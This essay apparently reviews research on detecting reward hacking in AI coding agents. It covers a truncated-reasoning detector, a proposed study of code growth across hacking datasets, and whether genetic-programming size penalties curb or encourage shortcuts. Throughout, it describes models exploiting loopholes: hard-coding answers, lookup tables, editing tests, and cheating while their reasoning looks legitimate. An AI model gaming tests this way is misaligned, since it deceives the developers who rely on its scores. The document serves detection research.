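*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that models cheat when cheating is easier than solving the task. A model that cheats should therefore need less of its written reasoning to earn the reward, even if it writes just as much.

To measure this, they cut the reasoning off at several points, make the model answer immediately and record the average reward. Here is an invented example:

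| Share of reasoning kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average reward, shortcut | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average reward, honest solution | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The score is the area under the line joining these points, which is 0.975 for the shortcut and 0.325 for the honest solution. A response counts as hacking if it scores above the model's average score before reinforcement learning.

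Wang and colleagues trained small Qwen models on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one mathematics setting, the prompt contained the correct answer disguised as a problem number. In one coding setting, the reward accepted any program containing the word `else`, so a model could get full marks by adding a pointless branch.

For a 3-billion-parameter model trained on problems with leaked answers, the method reached an F1 score near 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in code. Much larger models that read the full reasoning scored about 0.7 in mathematics and below 0.1 in code. The coding prompt told the model not to cheat and to say so if it used the leaked solution, but the model's reasoning still generally looked legitimate.

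The length of the reasoning changed in much the same way during training whether or not the model was learning to cheat, so it was not a useful signal. The two cases differed in how much of the reasoning the answer depended on. The deletion test measures something similar in code, so this result gives some reason to prefer it to a line count. The evidence is indirect, though, because surplus reasoning and surplus code may have different causes.

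The method can give false alarms when an honest model keeps writing after it has found the answer to an easy problem. It can miss hacks if the model was already cheating before training, since that raises the threshold. Unlike counting lines, which requires only the files, it also requires enough access to the model to restart it from partly finished reasoning.

### A study that would settle the matter

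Researchers could test code growth without generating new runs, because several suitable collections are already public:

| Source | Runs | Advantage | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jiang and colleagues | 173,561 | Many attempts at each problem | At most three short turns; labels cover only the final files |
| *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* | 2,225 on 89 tasks | Software detects planted hacks, so labels need no judge | Other hacks may go unlabelled |
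| Bercovich and colleagues | 3,632 hacking and 2,352 legitimate | Both kinds of run, on 331 tasks from three recent models | Some exploits alter system files rather than the program |
| MALT runs in *RH-Detect* | 286 hacking and 286 honest | Matched by task and model where possible | Few runs |

*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) looks like the best place to start because it has an average of 25 runs per task. Some of its prompts revealed more about the planted weakness than others, so the comparison should also match runs by prompt. *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) has a wider range of exploits, but its tasks include system administration, where there may be no single program to measure.

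The researchers would first replay each run's edits to recover every version of the program. For each hacking run, they would then label the first version that contains the shortcut. The labels must not depend on length. Quan and colleagues note that model judges have a known bias related to verbosity, which could create a false link between long programs and hacking. The study also shouldn't exclude very short programs, since a minimum length caused Jiang and colleagues' first set of labels to miss thousands of shortcuts.

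The main test would compare code growth in hacking and honest runs with the same task, model, prompt and number of revisions. It should measure growth only up to the version just before the shortcut, so that the shortcut's own lines aren't counted. A second comparison could include the shortcut, to see whether growth at least detects hacking when it happens. Results should be reported separately for added branches, replaced solutions and edited tests, because an overall average could hide their different effects on size.

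Each growth signal would have to beat a detector that uses only the program's current length, and then one that also uses the round number, the visible score and the number of failed submissions. A further test would add a model judge's verdict to those inputs. Bercovich and colleagues' judge had an AUC of 0.97 with access to the agent's reasoning and 0.92 without it, so growth has more room to improve detection when the reasoning is unavailable.

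To measure lead time, the researchers would use half the tasks to choose a threshold at which no more than 5% of honest runs ever set off the alarm. They would then apply that threshold to the other half. Suppose the alarm goes off at version 3, the shortcut appears at version 5 and the existing check, a held-out test, first fails at version 6. The alarm is two versions ahead of the shortcut and three ahead of the test failure. The study should count hacking runs with no alarm as misses instead of leaving them out of the average.

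Zhao and colleagues nearly made this measurement. They tracked the gap between visible and held-out scores at every step of their searches and found the worst gaps often widened over time. But they compared the gap with the length of a fixed reference program. Recording the length of the agent's own program at each step would show whether growth comes before the gap appears.

A related study could test whether the average program gets longer during training before hacking takes off. It could use the 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding problems that *SimHack* (2026) recorded step by step, if the data are released as planned. The training method and chance both affected when hacking began, so a pattern in one or two runs would prove little.

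The MALT set is small, but its 286 pairs could still rule out a strong effect. If the hacking and honest runs in each pair were equally likely to grow more, the hacking run would have the larger growth ratio in 44% to 56% of pairs about 95% of the time. So a result of 50% would make a true rate of 60% very unlikely.

The researchers should decide in advance what would count as failure. Growth would fail as an early warning if, at the same 5% false-alarm rate, it caught no more hacking runs on the held-back tasks than current length and round number did. It would also fail if most of its correct alarms came no earlier than the first failed held-out test. If hacking programs reliably grew less than honest ones, a monitor could look for unusually small programs instead, but that result would contradict premise 4.

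## What happens when size is penalised

Developers can act to reduce program size as well as monitor it. Genetic programming researchers have done this since the early 1990s, using size limits or parsimony pressure, which penalises larger programs during selection. These methods can keep programs short, but whether they also discourage cheating depends mostly on whether the honest solution is shorter than the shortcut.

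### Fixed limits

John Koza, who wrote the first book on genetic programming, limited trees to a depth of 17 levels. When crossover produced a deeper tree, his system kept one of the tree's parents instead.

According to the textbook chapter *GP Theory and its Applications*, that rule fills the population with programs that are almost too big, because parents near the limit have the most oversized children and so the system copies them most often. The chapter suggests giving oversized children a fitness of zero or trying crossover again. It also suggests setting the limit 50% to 200% above the estimated size of the smallest possible solution, though that size is hard to estimate for a task like writing a compiler.

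Dignum and Poli found that size limits can speed up bloat at first. On a logic problem with limits of 75 to 150 nodes, the most common program length rose faster over the first 10 to 15 generations than it did without a limit, and tighter limits made it rise faster still. They attribute this to crossover bias, which a limit strengthens by causing crossover to produce even more short programs. They recommend applying a limit only after the average size passes some threshold. This effect probably matters less for language models, which have no obvious tendency to produce tiny fragments.

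### Limits that rise with the score

Silva (2008), in *Controlling Bloat*, proposed a limit that rises only when a larger program proves its worth:

1. Set the limit low, but no lower than the depth of the deepest starting tree.
2. Accept every new program within the limit.
3. If a program exceeds the limit but is fitter than any program so far, accept it and raise the limit to its depth.
4. Replace any other oversized program with one of its parents.

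In the "heavy" version, the limit also falls when a new best program is smaller. Programs that exceed the lower limit can stay, but their children can't be deeper than the deeper parent.

Limits on depth worked well across four test problems. A similar limit on the number of nodes did worse in early tests, making good solutions harder to find on one of two problems.

A dynamic limit would suit a search that uses a language model, because it allows growth that raises the score. But that score comes from the visible tests, so a hard-coded branch that passes one more of them would also raise the limit.

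### A fixed penalty per node

The simplest form of parsimony pressure replaces a program's fitness f with f − c × s, where s is its size and c is the penalty per node. Here is its effect on the earlier example of four programs, with sizes of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitness scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3:

| Penalty per node | Penalised scores | Expected change in average size |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1, 2, 2, 3 | +3.75 |
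| 0.01 | 0.9, 1.8, 1.7, 2.6 | +3.57 |
| 0.05 | 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 | +1.67 |
| 0.065 | 0.35, 0.7, 0.05, 0.4 | −1.67 |

A penalty of 0.01 hardly slows growth, while one of 0.065 makes programs shrink. At 0.07, the third program's score would be negative, and fitness-proportional selection would stop working because selection probabilities can't be negative.

Other selection methods can handle negative scores, but a very large penalty still outweighs fitness almost entirely, so the search settles on tiny, useless programs. The right penalty varies between problems. Silva also notes that a penalty can trap the search at a local optimum, a program better than its close variants but not the best available.

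### The penalty that keeps average size constant

Poli and McPhee showed how to calculate the penalty instead of guessing it. With symmetric crossover, the expected change in average size is zero when size and the penalised score have zero covariance:

Cov(s, f − c × s) = 0

The covariance of size with itself is its variance, so this becomes:

Cov(s, f) − c × Var(s) = 0

c = Cov(s, f) / Var(s)

In the example, the sizes differ from their average of 25 by −15, −5, 5 and 15. The variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125, and the covariance was 7.5, so the penalty is 7.5 / 125 = 0.06 per node:

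| Size | Fitness | Penalty | Adjusted fitness | Chance of selection before | Chance after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 25% | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 25% | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 30% |

The average of size times adjusted fitness is now (4 + 16 + 6 + 24) / 4 = 12.5. The average size times the average adjusted fitness is 25 × 0.5, which is also 12.5, so the covariance is zero and the expected average size stays at 25.

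This value of c is also the slope of the best-fitting straight line on a graph of fitness against size. That line predicts a fitness of 1.7 for a 20-node program and 2.9 for a 40-node one. The shorter program's fitness is 0.3 above the line and the longer one's is only 0.1 above, so the shorter program is the most likely parent even though its fitness is lower. The method therefore favours programs with high fitness for their size, which can put a longer program at a disadvantage even if it does more of the task.

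The search has to recalculate c every generation because the covariance and variance keep changing. Average size can still drift a little, since the equation predicts only the expected change. A variant of the method makes average size follow a chosen schedule. In one set of runs described in *GP Theory and its Applications*, the target size rose and fell between 100 and 200 nodes.

### Tie-breakers and random rejection

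Another option is to use size only to break ties, so that the smaller program wins when two have the same fitness. This never sacrifices fitness for brevity, but it depends on ties being common. They are common on the 6-multiplexer, but rare when fitness is measured by a formula's exact error or a program's running time.

Double tournament makes size matter more often by holding one round of contests on fitness and another on size, in either order. In Silva's final comparison, the three methods that reached the best fitness were double tournament, Koza's fixed depth limit and the dynamic depth limit.

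The Tarpeian method, proposed by Riccardo Poli, gives a fitness of zero to a random share of the programs longer than average. In a large population with the same proportions as the four-program example, rejecting about 55% of the 30-node and 40-node programs would keep the average size at 25. The search saves time because it never runs the rejected programs, but it will sometimes throw away the best program in the population.

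### Can selection contain a language model's additions?

None of these methods can work in an unselected chain, because they all need a choice between programs. They can work in a scored search, but the calculated penalty assumes that producing children doesn't change the average size. If each revision adds d nodes on average, the penalty has to be larger:

c = (Cov(s, f) + d × f̄) / (Var(s) + d × s̄)

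For the four programs, adding two nodes per revision raises the penalty from 0.06 to about 0.066. Adding three raises it to 0.0675, which makes the third program's score negative.

Claude's code grew about 2.6-fold per revision in its fastest-growing chain. If revisions multiplied program size at that rate, the parents would have to average 9.6 nodes to keep the population's average at 25, but the smallest program in the example has 10. Favouring smaller parents can't offset growth that fast, so developers would also have to change the revisions or reject most of the long ones.

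*LLM-Meta-SR* uses GPT-4.1 Mini to write selection rules for genetic programming, with a prompt that sets a maximum of 30 lines. Because models don't always obey such limits, the search also considers length when deciding which programs survive. A program loses points for every rival that performs at least as well and is the same length or shorter. It loses more if the two have similar code, so a long program with an unusual approach can still survive.

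The best rule it found outperformed nine expert-designed rules on 116 datasets that the search hadn't used. According to the paper, length control improved the search, but the comparison with expert rules can't show by how much, because the system also had other improvements, such as expert advice in the prompt.

*Every Time I Hire a Linguist, Inference Costs Go Down* (2026) describes a search for programs that shorten prompts. The search manages complexity without penalising it. It sorts candidates into 48 cells by code complexity and by how much they compress the text, and keeps only the best program in each cell, so a long program never competes with a much simpler one. This keeps shortcuts from displacing much longer honest solutions, although a shortcut can still be the best program in its own cell.

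### Asking for less code

Developers can also get shorter code without selection by asking for it, but the effect on correctness is uncertain. On *SlopCodeBench*, the "anti-slop" prompt made code tidier but didn't raise pass rates.

A separate simplification pass carries a different risk, which is that the model may change what the program does. This happened in roughly a quarter of the simplifications that Dristi and Dwyer tested. In another study, a model simplified a program by deleting its input checks. Differential fuzzing that includes malformed inputs would catch some of these mistakes.

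In genetic programming, the timing of simplification also matters. Koza simplified programs after the search had finished. Silva cites evidence that removing redundant code during the search can make the search settle too early on a poor solution. If this happens because the redundant code was protecting programs from damage, simplifying between rounds may do less harm when a model makes the edits.

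### Size terms in training rewards

Training can reduce a model's tendency to write too much, but the details of the reward matter. *FrogNano* (2026), which describes the training of a small coding agent, penalises length only when the agent completes a task successfully. The agent has an allowance of N tokens. If it uses n tokens and n is larger than N, its reward is:

1 − α × ln(n / N)

With α set to 0.1, a success that uses twice the allowance earns 0.93, and one that uses ten times the allowance earns 0.77. Failure earns zero, so with these settings a long success still scores higher than a short failure. The penalty applies to everything the agent writes, not just the final program, so it doesn't directly target program size.

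*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) applies a similar rule to code repair. Its reward combines test results with the size of the edit, but every failed repair receives −0.2, so making a failed repair smaller doesn't help. Rules like these can still reward a short program that passes the tests by cheating.

*CROCODIL* (2026) scales the penalty to the task by comparing the model's edit with a human developer's edit of the same function. It measures the size of an edit as (characters changed + 1) × (lines changed + 1). If D_m is the size of the model's edit and D_h the size of the developer's, this part of the reward is:

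1 / (1 + α × D_m / D_h)

Here are some invented edits, with α set to 1:

| Edit | Characters changed | Lines changed | Size | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Hard-coded answer | 39 | 2 | 120 | 0.81 |
| Developer's fix | 99 | 4 | 500 | 0.50 |
| Larger honest fix | 199 | 9 | 2,000 | 0.20 |

The allowance grows with the task, which is fairer than a fixed limit. But the reward keeps rising as edits get smaller than the developer's, so the hard-coded answer gets a higher reward than the developer's fix. This part of the reward needs a good test of correctness alongside it. Capping it once an edit is as small as the developer's would remove the extra incentive to cheat.

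### Does shorter code do better on new cases?

The evidence from genetic programming is mixed. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* assumes that controlling program length can reduce overfitting. Its method adjusts the calculated penalty on length and detects overfitting from the correlation between programs' scores on training and validation data. If that correlation is weak, a high training score is a poor predictor of performance on new data.

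But Sambo (2021) found that bloat control reduced accuracy on test data, and questioned its overall benefits. Sambo instead measured a program's complexity by its running time and made programs race, which gave faster ones an advantage.

*IR4RL* (2026), which studies models that write code to reproduce an image, reports a more favourable result for language models. The original model often repeated drawing commands, which made the program longer without improving the picture. This is close to the definition of bloat. Adding a moderate length penalty to ordinary reinforcement learning shortened the programs and improved several measures of image quality on a benchmark.

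The paper's main method, which also rewards the model for partly finished drawings, did better on all six quality measures than every penalty tested, although one penalty produced even shorter programs. Better feedback on the task was therefore more useful than stronger pressure to shorten programs. The result may not carry over to programs judged by a few tests, because reproducing a whole image by accident is much harder than passing three tests with stored answers.

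### How a penalty can favour shortcuts

The main objection to penalising size is that many shortcuts are shorter than honest solutions. Even using size only to break ties can select the wrong program. The three-entry lookup table and the honest one-line digit function both pass the three visible tests, and the table is chosen because it has two fewer syntax-tree nodes.

In the C compiler example from *SpecBench*, the search selected the lookup table, which was shorter, even without a size penalty, and a penalty would have favoured it more.

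Penalties also do little to discourage small additions. In the earlier example, a 40-line solver passes 18 of 20 tests, and four hard-coded lines cover the other two. Those four lines add 10 percentage points to the score, or 2.5 per line. A penalty of more than 2.5 points per line would deter the shortcut, but it would also take over 100 points from the original solver, which scores only 90 before the penalty, so an empty file would score higher.

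Penalising size can also remove safeguards. If no test includes a negative number, a version of the digit function without its check for negative numbers will rank above one that has it, even if size is used only to break ties.

Penalising size also makes it less useful as a warning sign. If a search holds average size constant, growth will usually stay low in both honest and cheating runs. A model may also learn to keep a program's measured size down without simplifying it, for instance by putting a whole lookup table on one line. The measure could then stop being useful, as Jiang and colleagues' word-based detector did when they used it as a training penalty.

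### When a penalty helps

Size penalties do have advantages. They favour short programs, which are easier to review, and they discourage large lookup tables, although this second effect depends on the number of tests. With five visible tests, the digit function's lookup table has more nodes than the genuine one-line solution, so the tie-breaker selects the genuine solution.

The C compiler would need many more tests. With about 790 visible tests, the table would be as long as the 50,000-line reference. If both of the agent's programs kept the same pass rates, a penalty of just over 1.05 percentage points per 1,000 lines would let its genuine but incomplete compiler beat the table. At 1.12 points, the incomplete compiler would also beat the complete reference, so the safe range is only about 0.07 points wide. With 2,000 tests, a penalty of 0.38 points would be enough to reject the table, which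 leaves much more room for error.

The objection is therefore right when there are few tests and the honest solution is long, or when a small patch can raise the visible score. It is also right whenever the shortcut edits the tests, because a penalty on the program's size doesn't apply to those edits. The reply is right when memorising the tests takes much more code than solving the problem and the tests also cover the safeguards.

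Size is safest as a tie-breaker among programs that have already passed held-out tests and a check for deleted safeguards. Reviewers then have less code to read, and a shortcut that fails those checks is rejected however short it is. Developers who also want to use growth as a warning sign should measure it before the tie-breaker removes the longer versions.
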